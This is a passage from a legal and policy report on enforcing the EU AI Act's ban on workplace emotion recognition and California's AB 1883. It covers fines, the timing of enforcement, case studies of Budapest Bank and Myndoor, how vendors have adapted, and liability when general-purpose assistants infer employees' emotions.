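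According to *Chapter XII*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the penalty rules, a company that breaks an Article 5 prohibition can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures, under Article 99(6). A group with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €700 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €1 million up to €70,000. The lower limit matters here because some of the companies that sell emotion recognition are start-ups.

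In California, the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors will enforce AB 1883, with penalties of up to $500 per violation.

### Penalties came before powers

Under *Article 113* of the AI Act, the prohibitions applied from 2 February 2025 and the penalties chapter from 2 August 2025. But the article sets no early date for the market surveillance rules, which contain the powers to investigate, so those rules applied only from the Act's general starting date, 2 August 2026. The law firm Simmons & Simmons concluded in *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* that authorities could not investigate companies before then and probably could not fine them either.

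The European Commission also treats August 2026 as the start of enforcement. On 3 August, it announced that the AI Office and national authorities had begun enforcing the Act, including its rules on prohibited practices, on 2 August. So although penalties for breaking the ban have been available since August 2025, companies had little reason to fear them in the first year.

The Commission pointed out in its Guidelines that people could go to national courts in the meantime, because the prohibitions apply directly. That right does little to help an employee who doesn't know that software is analysing her voice.

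Many governments also missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. In March 2026, the Commission's public list had contact points for only eight of the 27 member states, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks how countries implement the Act, published a fuller count on 17 June 2026. Nine states had named both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which oversees the bodies that certify some AI products. Another twelve had a draft law, had made an announcement or had named only one of the two. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had named neither.

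Some of those countries may have caught up since. Poland's lower house, for example, had passed its law six days before the count.

Other sources give very different numbers. *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, an article by the law firm CMS, argues that member states did comply with their duty to notify the Commission. Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, lists 41 market surveillance authorities in the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. These sources probably differ mainly in what they count, since many existing inspectorates have some role under the Act. An employee with a complaint needs to know whether a particular authority already has the legal power to deal with it, and the Future of Life Institute's count comes closest to showing that.

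The table shows the position in five countries, according to the same count.

| Country | Who enforces the Act | Status on 17 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Fifteen existing bodies; the enterprise minister is the contact point until a new National AI Office takes over | In force |
| France | Existing authorities, coordinated by the directorate for competition, consumer affairs and fraud control | Draft law |
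| Netherlands | Ten sectoral authorities, coordinated by the data protection authority and the digital infrastructure inspectorate | Draft law |
| Germany | Federal Network Agency | Draft law, awaiting approval by parliament |
| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency | In force |

An authority may not be ready even after a government has named it. Italy named its authorities in a law that took effect in October 2025. But in late July 2026, days before enforcement began, the decree on their powers was still a draft, and the country's data protection authority, Garante Privacy (2026), was giving its opinion on it.

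### Budapest Bank

Budapest Bank recorded all its customer service calls. Every night, software searched the new recordings for keywords and estimated how each caller had felt. It also measured silences, interruptions, and the speed, volume and tone of speech, according to Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022). The software then ranked callers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, and employees chose which customers to call back.

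The bank also used the results of the analysis to rate the quality of its employees' work, according to CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI*. Lewis Silkin reports that the software analysed the employees' own voices to measure their performance, and that the bank had no system to protect them.

The Hungarian data protection authority learned about the software by chance during another procedure. Its summary, published by the EDPB as *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), says the authority opened an investigation in 2021 because the bank's privacy information didn't clearly mention the analysis. The investigation covered May 2018 to September 2021. Throughout that time, the bank never told callers that software was analysing their mood, and it gave them no way to object. It told the authority that a notice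 would have made the introduction to each call too long.

The bank argued that the software stored no identifiable data. The authority rejected this because each call had a number that could lead back to the customer. The authority also rejected the bank's claim that it made no automated decisions. Employees decided whom to call, but the software's ranking influenced them, and the authority considered that enough to make the decisions automated. Lewis Silkin found this reading surprisingly broad, since the relevant GDPR article concerns decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

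The bank's own documents were some of the best evidence against it. The GDPR requires an impact assessment before high-risk uses of personal data. In its assessment, the bank confirmed that the software used AI and created a high risk for people's rights, but it had not put the safeguards it described into practice.

On 8 February 2022, the authority fined the bank 250 million forints, or about €665,000. This was then Hungary's largest data protection fine, according to DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case*. The authority also ordered the bank to stop analysing customers' emotions unless it could make the practice comply with the GDPR. The bank had to limit its analysis of employees to what the analysis's purpose required, and tell them about it.

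The order therefore allowed the bank, in principle, to start again if it had a valid legal basis, a proper assessment and honest notices. Article 5(1)(f) would now forbid the bank to infer its employees' emotions from their voices even if it met those conditions, unless it had a medical or safety reason. It would still allow the bank to rank angry customers.

DLA Piper reports that the authority also criticised the software for predicting emotions poorly, and thought that AI should assess people's emotions only in rare cases, such as the treatment of some patients. Poor accuracy matters under the GDPR because a company that relies on its "legitimate interests" has to weigh them against the rights of the people affected, and software that doesn't work can't do much for those interests. More accurate software would therefore give the bank a better argument under the GDPR, but would make no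 difference under Article 5(1)(f).

Hungary has since made its Minister for Enterprise Development the market surveillance authority that enforces the AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute. The data protection authority, which spent months working out what Budapest Bank's software did, is listed only as a body that protects fundamental rights. Such bodies can request documents about high-risk systems.

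### Myndoor

The Italian data protection authority inspected Myndoor, a start-up near Milan, on 3 and 4 June 2025, after newspapers reported that public bodies were using the company's plug-in to analyse their employees' chat messages. The company told inspectors that a public body named in the reports had not bought the plug-in. The resulting decision, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 14 maggio 2026* (2026), therefore deals with what the product could allow employers to do in general.

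An employer buys the plug-in for Slack or Microsoft Teams, and each employee decides whether to use it. For those who do, an AI model analyses the wording of their work messages, estimates how stressed they are and offers suggestions. Myndoor said it deleted the messages after analysing them and never linked the data to employees' names.

The employer couldn't see anyone's messages or individual results. The Garante approved of this design and compared the plug-in to health insurance or counselling that an employer pays for without finding out who uses it.

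The Garante was concerned about an optional weekly report that gave the employer the overall stress level of the plug-in's users. Myndoor produced the report only if at least ten employees had the plug-in switched on. The report covered the whole workforce instead of single departments, and the employer could view it only on Myndoor's platform. One company had received such reports, and the Garante found that the company didn't have the information needed to identify anyone.

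A minimum of ten users doesn't guarantee anonymity. Suppose an employer knows that eleven people use the plug-in and sees an average stress score of 40 out of 100. The next week, one of them is on holiday and the average drops to 36. The eleven scores added up to 440 and the remaining ten add up to 360. If nobody else's score has changed, the absent employee's score was 80.

Garante Privacy gave no such calculation, but it couldn't rule out employers identifying individual users in future. It said the risk depended on the organisation's size and the characteristics of its staff.

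The decision relies heavily on Italian labour law. The Workers' Statute of 1970 forbids employers to collect information that is irrelevant to the job, and breaking this rule can be a crime. Article 113 of the Italian privacy code refers to the rule, so employers must obey it to process employees' data lawfully. The Garante concluded that the rule covers employees' stress and emotional state, so employers may not collect information about them.

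Myndoor had also described its purpose as "preventive medicine, diagnosis and assistance". That didn't help, because Italian law reserves these tasks in the workplace for the occupational doctor. Employers may not check their employees' health on their own initiative.

The Garante issued a warning without a fine. It had no proof that any employer had received personal data, and the GDPR allows authorities to warn a company about planned processing that would probably break the law. Myndoor must now ensure that employers learn nothing from the system about its users, even indirectly through the report. If it sends an employer data in breach of the GDPR, it could face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication.

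The Garante's warning cites only the GDPR and the Italian privacy code. Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act appears earlier, in the reasoning, where the Garante argues that a product must also comply with the separate rules on AI. The Garante takes the ban as confirmation that employers must not receive information about their staff that an AI system has inferred. PPC Land also calls the decision one of Europe's first enforcement actions to invoke both laws at a workplace, and describes the warning as covering likely violations of both, which overstates the role of the AI Act.

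The Garante could hardly have gone further in May 2026, because the market surveillance rules did not yet apply and Italy had named its cybersecurity agency as the market surveillance authority.

The reference to Article 5(1)(f) is still surprising, because the plug-in analyses typed words, which the ban does not cover according to the Commission's Guidelines. The Garante quoted the article without explaining how it could apply to text.

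It may read the ban more broadly than the Commission does. More likely, it cited the ban as extra support for a conclusion it had already reached under Italian law. The ban forbids the sale and use of systems that infer emotions at work, whoever sees the results, so if it had thought the ban covered the plug-in, it should have objected to the whole product. Instead, it approved of the version in which only the employee sees the results.

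The Garante also expressly left open whether the stress scores were reliable, although the Hungarian authority had counted unreliability against Budapest Bank. It didn't need to decide, because Italian law bars employers from having this information even if it is accurate. That rule dates from 1970 and puts the power argument for a ban into law. Because of it, a vendor that switches from voice to text may escape the AI Act's ban and still break Italian law.

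### Why violations are hard to find

One authority learned about the software from another procedure, and the other from press reports that were at least partly wrong about who was using it. Neither investigation began with a complaint from an employee or a customer.

The most basic difficulty is that people can't see or hear software infer their emotions. A headset works the same way whether the software only transcribes an agent's words or also scores her anger. She may find out if the software shows her a prompt, such as the coffee cup icon at MetLife, or if a manager mentions a score. If the scores go only to a dashboard she never sees, she won't know there is anything to complain about until they affect her pay, and perhaps not even then.

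Yet the European Commission expects complaints to make an "essential contribution" to enforcement. The duty to inform people about emotion recognition makes permitted systems visible, but it doesn't solve this problem, because an employer who knowingly breaks the ban is unlikely to announce it. Budapest Bank ignored its duty to inform under the GDPR for years.

People inside the company know more, especially the technicians who set up the software and the managers who receive the scores. The AI Office has opened a confidential whistleblower channel for people who work with AI providers, and its complaint tool covers only the providers it supervises. A human resources assistant at a call centre in Lisbon would normally have to go to a Portuguese authority. As of June 2026, Portugal had announced which authority that would be but had not finished setting up its system.

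Even if somebody complains, an employer may be able to switch off emotion scoring before an inspector arrives, because it is often one feature in a larger product. The source code would show that the software can score emotions, but not whether the employer had used that feature before the visit. To find that out, the inspector needs a history of the settings, a record of who saw the scores, or data from the vendor's servers, which may be in another country.

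Deleting data quickly protects employees, and privacy law encourages it, but it also makes past violations harder to prove. Budapest Bank's software kept its results for 45 days, so an inspector who arrived two months after the bank stopped using it would have found no scores. Myndoor deleted messages as soon as it had analysed them.

The inspector then has to show that the software inferred an emotion from biometric data. A dashboard might show only a score for "energy" or "engagement". To find out whether the score measures fatigue or boredom, and whether it comes from a voice or a transcript, the inspector may have to study how the vendor trained the model. Market surveillance authorities have the right to do this, but they also need staff with the skills to do it.

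Data protection authorities have one advantage because the GDPR requires many employers to describe their data processing in writing. Those documents can reveal a violation, as they did in Budapest. The AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, but employers don't write compliance files for systems they are banned from using.

Vendors have to advertise, so they are easier to find than their customers. An authority can read a vendor's website, ask for a demonstration and then request its documents. One vendor's customer list could identify hundreds of employers. This approach is harder in California, where the law binds only employers.

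### Few cases could also mean compliance

If authorities bring few cases under Article 5(1)(f), defenders of the law can reasonably argue that few companies are breaking it. The fines are large, many employers gain little from knowing their staff's moods, and big companies have lawyers who know about such laws. Emotion recognition may also have been rare in European workplaces before the ban, since the OECD's survey of managers found that few European firms monitored their workers' conversations at all.

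But the number of cases alone can't settle the question. The number of violations that authorities discover each year is roughly the number of violators multiplied by the chance of discovering each one. Authorities would find about two cases a year if there were 20 violators with a one in ten chance of discovery, or 2,000 violators with a one in 1,000 chance.

The chance of discovery also affects how much the fines deter. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum fine is €70 million. If the chance of discovery is one in ten each year, the expected fine is at most €7 million a year. If it is one in 1,000, the expected fine is at most €70,000, which could be less than the company hopes to gain from the software. Real fines are usually well below the maximum, though bad publicity adds to the cost of being caught.

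Enforcement is only four months old, so the number of cases is very weak evidence either way. The Garante took just over eleven months from its first inspection of Myndoor to its decision. An investigation that began on 2 August 2026 and moved at the same pace would end in July 2027. On 18 November, national governments discussed their experience with market surveillance and prohibited practices at a meeting of the AI Board, which brings them together. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) mentions no particular case in its summary of the meeting. Market surveillance authorities must report to the Commission every year and inform it of the measures they take, so a better record should follow.

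Random inspections would be the best way to tell compliance from poor detection. If an authority inspected 300 randomly chosen call centres and found no violations, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of call centres were breaking the ban. (For a sample of *n* with no violations, the upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ *n*.) This assumes that inspectors notice every violation; if they noticed only half, the limit would be 2%. An authority that waits for complaints can't make such an estimate, because it doesn't know how many violations go unreported.

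Vendors' records would be easier to examine. A vendor that runs its software in the cloud may be able to see how many European employers had emotion scoring switched on in January 2025 and how many still had it on a year later. A steep fall would be good evidence that the ban worked without any fines, although the records would not show whether employers had built their own tools or switched vendors.

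If most of the violations that authorities discover had lasted only a few weeks, that would also suggest detection is working. Budapest Bank's software had been running for more than three years, and the authority found it only because it was looking into something else.

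## How have vendors and employers adapted?

Vendors publish product pages and terms of use, so their response to the ban is easier to follow than their customers'. These documents are good evidence of what vendors sell but not of what is legal, since vendors benefit from a lenient reading of the law.

A ban is meant to make companies change their products, so a redesign may be compliance rather than evasion. The best test of evasion is whether the employer still learns how its workers feel. Companies have had almost two years to adapt to the EU's ban, but California's isn't in force yet, so its effects can only be predicted.

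### Withdrawals and returns

Two of the best-known withdrawals happened before the ban. HireVue, which sells software for job interviews, announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing candidates' faces, though its software still assessed their answers. EPIC had earlier complained about the company to the US Federal Trade Commission. In June 2022, Microsoft announced that it would retire the emotion feature of its face analysis service, partly because scientists don't agree on what emotions are. It kept the technology for accessibility uses, such as its app for blind people. Vendors can therefore withdraw a feature because of criticism alone, so it is harder to tell how much of any later decline the ban caused.

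Large companies are still interested in emotion recognition and have filed patents on it, although most patents never become products. According to The Irish Times, Microsoft filed a patent in the past few years on recording body language and expressions in meetings, and Amazon and Nvidia have filed patents on inferring emotions from voices or other audio.

Scott (2026), in *EU AI Act Shock*, writes that since the ban "a handful" of vendors have quietly removed sentiment and engagement displays from their European versions while keeping transcription and summaries. If so, this is the kind of redesign the ban was meant to cause. But Scott also says that a "stunning number" of vendors still sell the banned features, and names no companies in either group.

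MorphCast, the service that a writer for The Atlantic tried on her own face, seems to have left the EU and come back. MorphCast (2026) says in a policy last updated on 29 May 2026 that it has "resumed the availability of its products within the European Union", but not when or why it had stopped. The policy mentions the proposed delay to the high-risk duties, which negotiators had agreed three weeks earlier. That delay may have made the EU more attractive again, although the ban on emotion recognition at work had not changed.

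MorphCast also stresses that its core technology was on the market before the AI Act entered into force and that it hasn't retrained the model since. EDRi points out that systems on the market before 2 December 2027 may avoid the Act's full duties for high-risk systems unless their providers modify them substantially. A vendor therefore has a reason to leave an old model unchanged, even if retraining would make it more accurate or fairer. The workplace ban has no exemption for old systems, so the model's age doesn't help an employer who uses it on staff.

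A product change can easily look like a withdrawal, as with Hume AI, an American company that measures expression in voices and faces. Its *Expression Measurement API FAQ* lists 14 June 2026 as the last day customers could use an earlier service, but gives no reason for the closure. The company's current service, documented in *Expression Measurement API*, offers 413 labels for expressions in speech and 48 for expressions in faces, and the documentation suggests using it to monitor live calls.

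### From voices to transcripts

Genesys, which sells call-centre software, says in *How does the EU emotion AI ban affect customer sentiment analysis* that the ban doesn't apply to its sentiment analysis because the software scores phrases in transcripts rather than voices, and uses no biometric data. The company says the same about Agent Empathy Analysis, which assesses agents' empathy and emotional intelligence from the language they use.

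This is not clear evidence that Genesys changed its product, which may already have complied with the law. In Sahani and Dey's *Response to the EU AI Act* (2024), a thread on Genesys' user forum, a company employee was already directing customers to that explanation in October 2024, more than three months before the ban took effect.

The Commission's Guidelines support Genesys's position on written messages but don't settle whether it holds for transcripts, which software makes from voices. Genesys can also argue that its empathy score measures a skill and need not be an inference about the agent's emotions. An agent who says "I'm so sorry, that must have been frustrating" has shown that skill, whatever she feels about the caller.

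That argument matters more in California, where it makes no difference whether the data come from a voice or a transcript. A California employer could probably use software to check whether agents apologise to angry callers. Its legal case would be weaker if the software reported which agents were losing patience, because impatience is a feeling.

The move to text helps the worker somewhat, because she can usually choose her words more easily than her tone, and if she disputes a score, she and her manager can both read the transcript. But her employer may still get a score for every call, and tired or unhappy people often show it in what they write and say. A vendor that replaced voice analysis with an equally revealing analysis of transcripts would probably comply with the ban as the Commission reads it, while leaving the worker almost as exposed.

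She would have some protection, because the AI Act classes systems that evaluate workers' performance as high-risk whatever data they use. But the duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, and they permit the scoring.

### New names for the same score

The word "sentiment" often suggests text, but some vendors use it for voice analysis. Intel's *Audio Analyzer*, a software library for developers, has an optional "Sentiment" feature that by default runs an emotion recognition model on the speaker's voice. Intel isn't breaking the ban merely by offering the library, since developers could use it in a game or on callers. But a call centre that bought a product built on the library might see only a "sentiment" score and assume the software was reading transcripts. *Could Your Contact Center's Sentiment Tool Break EU Rules?* (Fisher, 2026) therefore advises call centres to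 ask what data the software uses and what it infers.

"Attention" and "engagement" are harder to classify. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes tools that use webcams to judge from workers' movements and facial expressions whether they are attentive enough. An employer could argue that attention isn't an emotion. That argument has some force in California, where the law doesn't define "emotional state". It is weaker in an EU school, because the Commission says schools may not infer pupils' attention. In *Prohibited practices*, Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, also lists an AI system that monitors the attention of students or teachers among its examples of banned uses.

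The new name doesn't exempt a product that also openly measures emotions. In its terms of use, MorphCast (2026) says its Zoom plug-in provides real-time "attention, engagement, and emotion analytics." An EU employer that used the plug-in on its staff would break the ban unless it had a medical or safety reason or stayed within the Guidelines' allowance for training.

Exam software can comply more easily, because cheating is a behaviour, not an emotion. Harvard University Information Technology's *EU AI Act Prohibited Use Cases* lists software that detects prohibited behaviour during tests as high-risk under the AI Act rather than banned. A vendor can therefore keep a feature that detects a second person in the room and remove one that reports anxiety. That would be a real redesign, since the university would no longer receive information about the student's feelings. By contrast, 4 Little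 Trees, a Hong Kong product that shows teachers whether pupils seem happy or angry, would lose much of its function without its emotion labels.

Hume AI makes the most sophisticated argument about what to call the technology. It says it measures expressions, and that its scores are "not a direct readout of what someone is experiencing". A high score for doubt means that an average listener or viewer would probably describe the expression as doubt. This description is fair, and close to what critics of emotion recognition have asked companies to say.

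The claim that a model only predicts observers' labels is less convincing as a legal defence. Nearly all emotion recognition models learn from such labels, so if predicting them didn't count as inferring emotions, the ban would cover almost nothing. Recital 18 excludes the detection of obvious expressions such as a smile, but not their use to infer an emotion. An employer who looks for signs of doubt in an interview is presumably trying to infer whether the candidate has doubts.

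Hume AI illustrates its service on its product page with a caller who has been on hold for twenty minutes and scores 0.68 for frustration, 0.34 for tiredness and 0.12 for interest. If the caller were an employee in the EU, her employer could have the tiredness score but not the frustration score, although both come from the same few seconds of speech. To comply, the employer would have to go through hundreds of labels and switch off or discard those that refer to emotions.

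### Leaving it to the customer

Vendors of general tools often make customers responsible for using the tools legally. This can be enough under the Guidelines if the vendor excludes prohibited uses and acts on misuse.

MorphCast's terms exclude some uses in fair detail, but the exclusions are narrower than the ban. They forbid customers to infer the emotions of employees and job candidates "for the purpose of making employment, disciplinary, performance-evaluation, or termination decisions", whereas Article 5(1)(f) forbids the inference itself. A manager who used MorphCast to track her team's moods on Zoom so that she could run better meetings would break the EU ban but not that clause. Similarly, MorphCast's clause on education forbids "mandatory engagement scoring", which wrongly implies that schools may use voluntary scoring.

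MorphCast's EU policy fills the gap by prohibiting any use that the AI Act expressly prohibits. So the company has probably excluded the right uses on paper, but a customer who reads only the specific clauses will misunderstand which uses are allowed. The company's legal analysis may also not have been very rigorous. *Emotion AI and AI Act Compliance*, an earlier MorphCast article, says that its author worked through examples of possible uses with Google's Gemini.

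The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with the product, because MorphCast sells most of its services only for professional use and many people on a professional Zoom call are at work. Some lawful uses remain, such as analysing members of the public at a webinar. Analysing a client's purchasing manager during a sales call may also be lawful. The ban does not mention customers, but it is unclear whether it covers customers who are themselves at work.

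MorphCast would struggle to notice misuse because its software analyses faces on the user's own device and doesn't send images or individual scores to the company. This is good for privacy, but MorphCast can't see whether a face belongs to a customer or an employee. It can ask its clients how they use the software and cancel their licences. It can also stop the software from running in a whole country, which would be effective but would block legal uses too.

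Hume AI's exclusions are much vaguer. The lists of forbidden conduct in its *Terms of Service* (2026) and *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) rule out illegal uses but don't mention inferring emotions at work or in education. The terms also forbid customers to submit the GDPR's special categories of data, such as health data, but this does little to prevent emotion recognition because data about emotions often fall outside those categories.

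Hume's product page advertises the service for job interviews, to highlight moments in "candidate conversations" for closer review. The Commission says the ban covers recruitment. If Hume sold the service to an EU employer for that purpose, a general clause against illegal use would be a poor defence, because the buyer would be using it as advertised. In California, the same use on outside candidates would probably be legal.

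### Analysing only the callers

A call centre in the EU can lawfully keep analysing callers' voices, but Scott and Fisher both point out that one system often analyses both sides of the call. If the phone system records each speaker on a separate channel, the company can switch off analysis of the agent's channel. If it mixes the voices into one recording, the software has to work out who is speaking and will mistakenly assign some of the agent's speech to the caller.

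California's AB 1883 is less clear, but it probably allows employers to score callers' emotions. It forbids them to use AI "on employees" to recognise "an individual's emotional state", and "on employees" most naturally means that the employees are the people whose emotions the software analyses. But a caller is also an individual, so a lawyer could argue that the ban covers software that records an agent's call and scores only the customer.

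Employers can still use callers' emotion scores to judge agents. Suppose the software finds that 30% of one agent's callers sound angry at the end of the call, compared with 15% for her colleagues. A manager may conclude that she handles calls badly, although she may just get the most difficult customers. The ban doesn't apply because the employer hasn't inferred anything about her feelings. Scoring only callers keeps her own mood private, but it doesn't protect her from a bad review based on difficult customers or misread emotions.

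### Coaching, wellbeing and safety

The Guidelines allow emotion recognition for training only if the results don't affect how the employer treats the worker, but some advice to the industry describes a much broader exception. In *What Does the EU AI Act Really Mean for Contact Centres?*, Adams tells call centres to avoid or reassess tools that infer emotions unless they are clearly out of scope or "used only for non-decision-making support". Article 5 has no exception for tools used only for support.

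Even genuine training is hard to separate from pay. Technology's Legal Edge, a law blog, describes an imaginary sales team whose software compares the calls of the best and worst performers. The company ranks everyone on a monthly leaderboard and pays largely by commission. The software mainly analyses customers but can also pick up how enthusiastic the salespeople sound. If a salesperson lost pay or a promotion and sued, the employer might struggle to prove that the emotion scores played no part.

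Taken literally, the Guidelines' condition that training must have no impact on the working relationship might be impossible to meet in such a team, because training that worked would raise some people's commissions. The condition is probably meant to forbid using scores in decisions about staff. An employer could satisfy that by letting only the salesperson see her scores, which would be an improvement for her. Hume's suggestion that "teams" use its scores to review sales calls is riskier, because a team usually includes a manager. California's law has no exception for training, so even private coaching would be legally doubtful there, and coaching that a manager can see would probably be illegal.

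Scott describes "agent wellbeing" dashboards that show emoji faces next to call-centre agents' names. Presenting the software as a wellbeing tool doesn't help an employer legally in the EU or California. The Commission doesn't accept general wellbeing as a medical reason, and California has no medical exception.

Safety is a better defence. MorphCast allows employers to infer workers' emotions for a specific medical or safety purpose if they write the purpose down first, use the software no more than necessary, get everyone's explicit consent and, where the law requires it, assess the effects on privacy. These conditions resemble those in the Guidelines, but MorphCast leaves out the CE mark that the Commission requires for therapeutic uses. It also doesn't explain how narrowly the Commission reads "safety", so a shop might wrongly think that preventing theft by its cashiers qualifies.

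An employer that measured a crane operator's stress only to stop a dangerous machine would be doing what lawmakers meant to permit, but California's safety provision is unclear about whether such a system would be legal.

### Research and group averages

iMotions, which sells software for studying human behaviour, openly accepts that its analysis of faces and voices is emotion recognition. iMotions argues that the ban doesn't cover research in which the participants "happen to be" students or employees, because researchers aren't analysing them in that role. It advises customers not to study students during lectures, tests or exams until authorities provide further guidance, and notes that the Act has no general exception for research. It wrote this before the Commission published its Guidelines and said it would review its position.

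The argument is fairly strong for a psychology experiment in which students volunteer and their teachers never see the results. It is weaker for a company that tests advertisements on its own staff, because the staff are at work and may find it hard to refuse, and the company could learn how individuals react. The Act's exemption for scientific research may not cover market research. In California, a company that used the software on employees would probably break the state's law, which has no research exception.

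Looking only at group averages rarely makes an employer compliant in the EU when the data is biometric, because the software usually has to infer each person's emotions before it can average them. MorphCast, for example, charges for its video-call products by adding up the time for each person tracked. An employer that saw only a team's average mood would know less about each worker, which is a real benefit in a large team, but it would still be using a system that infers individuals' emotions at work. California's ban probably applies too.

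### Selling the software elsewhere

As EDRi complains, EU companies may still export systems that they can't sell to employers at home, because the Act applies mainly to systems that companies supply or use in the EU. It also applies to providers and deployers elsewhere if people in the EU use the system's output.

Suppose a Portuguese retailer moves its call centre to Manila and a European vendor supplies software that scores the agents' voices for anger. The ban probably applies if supervisors in Lisbon receive the scores, but probably not if only supervisors in Manila do, even though the agents' work and customers are the same.

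California's law binds only employers, so MorphCast, based in San Rafael, can keep selling emotion recognition to employers inside and outside the state.

European rules can also spread through contracts. MorphCast applies its list of prohibited practices in every country, so an employer in Texas that used the software to decide whom to dismiss would be breaking its contract, even if it broke no law. Fisher expects that vendors may redesign features for the EU and make the same changes for American customers. Maintaining one version can be cheaper than maintaining two, but a vendor with many American customers who want emotion scores has a good reason to pay for a second.

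### Which responses protect workers?

Unless otherwise noted, each row in the table describes an employer using the system on its own staff. The EU column follows the Commission's interpretation.

| Response | Example | EU | California | Does the employer still learn how workers feel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove emotion inference | Microsoft's face service | Lawful | Lawful | No, unless it buys another tool |
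| Analyse transcripts | Genesys | Unclear, probably lawful | Depends on whether the score describes a feeling or a skill | Often |
| Call the result "expression" | Hume AI | Probably unlawful | Probably unlawful | Yes |
| Add "attention" and "engagement" to emotion scores | MorphCast's Zoom plug-in | Unlawful | Unlawful | Yes |
| Score only callers | Voice analysis with the agent's channel off | Lawful with notice | Probably lawful | No, but it may judge them by callers' moods |
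| Use for training only | Private coaching on sales calls | Allowed by the Guidelines, but a court might disagree | Doubtful | No, if only the worker sees the scores |
| Present as wellbeing | Dashboards described by Scott | Unlawful | Unlawful | Yes |
| Use for safety | Stress monitoring near dangerous machines | Lawful under strict conditions | Unclear | Yes, for a limited purpose |
| Study staff as research subjects | iMotions | Doubtful | Probably unlawful | Depends on who sees the results |
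| Sell abroad | An EU vendor's software in a Manila call centre | Lawful if nobody in the EU uses the output | Sale is lawful | Yes |

### How many employers stopped?

No one knows how many employers gave up emotion recognition because of the ban. Vendors' terms and product pages don't show it, and Scott's unnamed "handful" of vendors could serve few employers or many. Even a documented drop in use might not be due to the ban, because employers also abandon or scale back monitoring when staff object. Meta scaled back a plan to collect employees' mouse movements and keystrokes for that reason, according to The Irish Times.

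Vendors could provide part of the answer. MorphCast bills most customers by the minute of faces analysed, so it presumably knows how its European business changed when it left and returned. But if a call centre cancelled its voice analysis and bought a transcript tool from another company, the first vendor's records would make it look as if the call centre had stopped analysing emotions.

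## What happens when a general-purpose model can read emotions?

An employer may not need to buy an emotion recognition product. General assistants that accept audio or video can describe how a person sounds or looks, and some of the models behind them already match human observers fairly well. Although the assistant wasn't sold for this purpose and has no dashboard showing a score, a manager can upload a recorded call and ask, "Did she sound annoyed with the customer?"

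The EU ban fits products like call-centre voice analysis, whose vendors advertise their purpose. With a general assistant, the purpose becomes clear only when a user asks it to read someone's emotions. Authorities also lose one of their best leads, the vendor's customer list, because a general assistant's customers include every kind of business and the list doesn't show who is analysing whose mood.

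### Who is liable when a manager asks?

If the manager works at the call centre in Lisbon, up to three companies could be responsible: the developer of the model, a software firm that built a meeting assistant on it, and the call centre.

The call centre is in the weakest position, because the supplier's terms of use can't protect it. The ban also has no minimum scale, so one question about one recording is enough to breach it. The manager could legally have listened to the call and drawn her own conclusion.

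The manager isn't personally the deployer if she acts within her employer's procedures and under its control. It is less clear who the deployer is if she uses her own account against company policy. The European Commission defines a deployer's authority as responsibility for deciding to use a system and for how it is used, and the call centre could argue that it took on neither. The manager might then be the deployer herself, since the Act's exemption for private use doesn't cover work. But the call centre would struggle to make this argument if it acted on her findings or knew that its managers were using their own accounts.

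The employer could still avoid the ban if its assistant turns speech into text and analyses only the words, because the Commission reads the ban as applying only to systems that use biometric data. Other assistants process the sound itself. The call centre may not know which kind it has, and an update could change how its assistant works.

If the manager requests only a summary and the assistant adds that the agent "grew frustrated", the software has inferred an emotion that nobody wanted to know about. The ban covers the use of systems "to infer emotions", which could describe either the employer's aim or the software's output. A court that looked at the aim might excuse an employer for a stray remark, but probably not for collecting such remarks for performance reviews.

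### What the software firm may sell

Read literally, the words "for this specific purpose" in Article 5(1)(f) apply only to putting a system into service, not to selling or using it. Footnote 152 of the Guidelines concerns technology "capable of inferring emotions". Taken together, the two passages could support an argument that a firm breaks the ban by selling employers any system that can infer emotions.

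But that reading would outlaw the sale of almost any speech-capable assistant to an office or school. The European Commission can hardly have meant that, because in section 2.7 of the same document it accepts general-purpose systems with this ability. The Commission also reads the words "for this specific purpose" narrowly in the neighbouring ban on building facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping (the indiscriminate collection of images). It says that ban covers only tools for untargeted scraping, not every scraping tool that could build such a database.

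The footnote makes more sense as a point about timing. When a vendor sells an anger detector, the software hasn't yet inferred anything about the buyer's staff, so an authority has to look at what the product can do. On this reading, the vendor can't argue that its product is harmless until someone uses it, and general assistants stay legal.

A meeting tool with a "team mood" panel falls between an anger detector and a general assistant, because emotion recognition is only a secondary function. Its vendor might cite paragraph 270 of the Guidelines, which excuses some crowd-monitoring systems because assessing employees isn't their "primary objective". But that passage is about security guards who happen to be in view, while a team mood panel is aimed at employees.

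The Act's definition of biometric categorisation, which means sorting people into groups by their biometric data, is a better guide. It exempts a feature that is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. The European Commission's examples include a filter that lets online shoppers preview a product on themselves. The definition of emotion recognition has no such exemption, although lawmakers knew how to write one. The mood panel probably wouldn't qualify anyway, because a meeting tool can produce transcripts without it.

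The most workable reading of the ban distinguishes features that a firm builds or advertises from abilities that the underlying model has. Under this reading, a firm breaks the ban if it adds a mood panel for employers, but not if its assistant can answer a manager's question about an employee's mood, provided the firm meets the duties below.

### What the model's developer must do

A developer that supplies only the model has a good defence, because Article 5 applies to AI systems and the Act treats a model as a component of a system. The software firm that adds the interface is the system's provider. But large developers usually run their own assistants, which makes them providers too.

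Section 2.7 sets a fairly demanding general standard for providers. They should not release systems that are "reasonably likely" to behave, or be directly used, in a prohibited way. The European Commission expects them to take "effective and verifiable" measures against foreseeable misuse, as far as these are feasible and proportionate.

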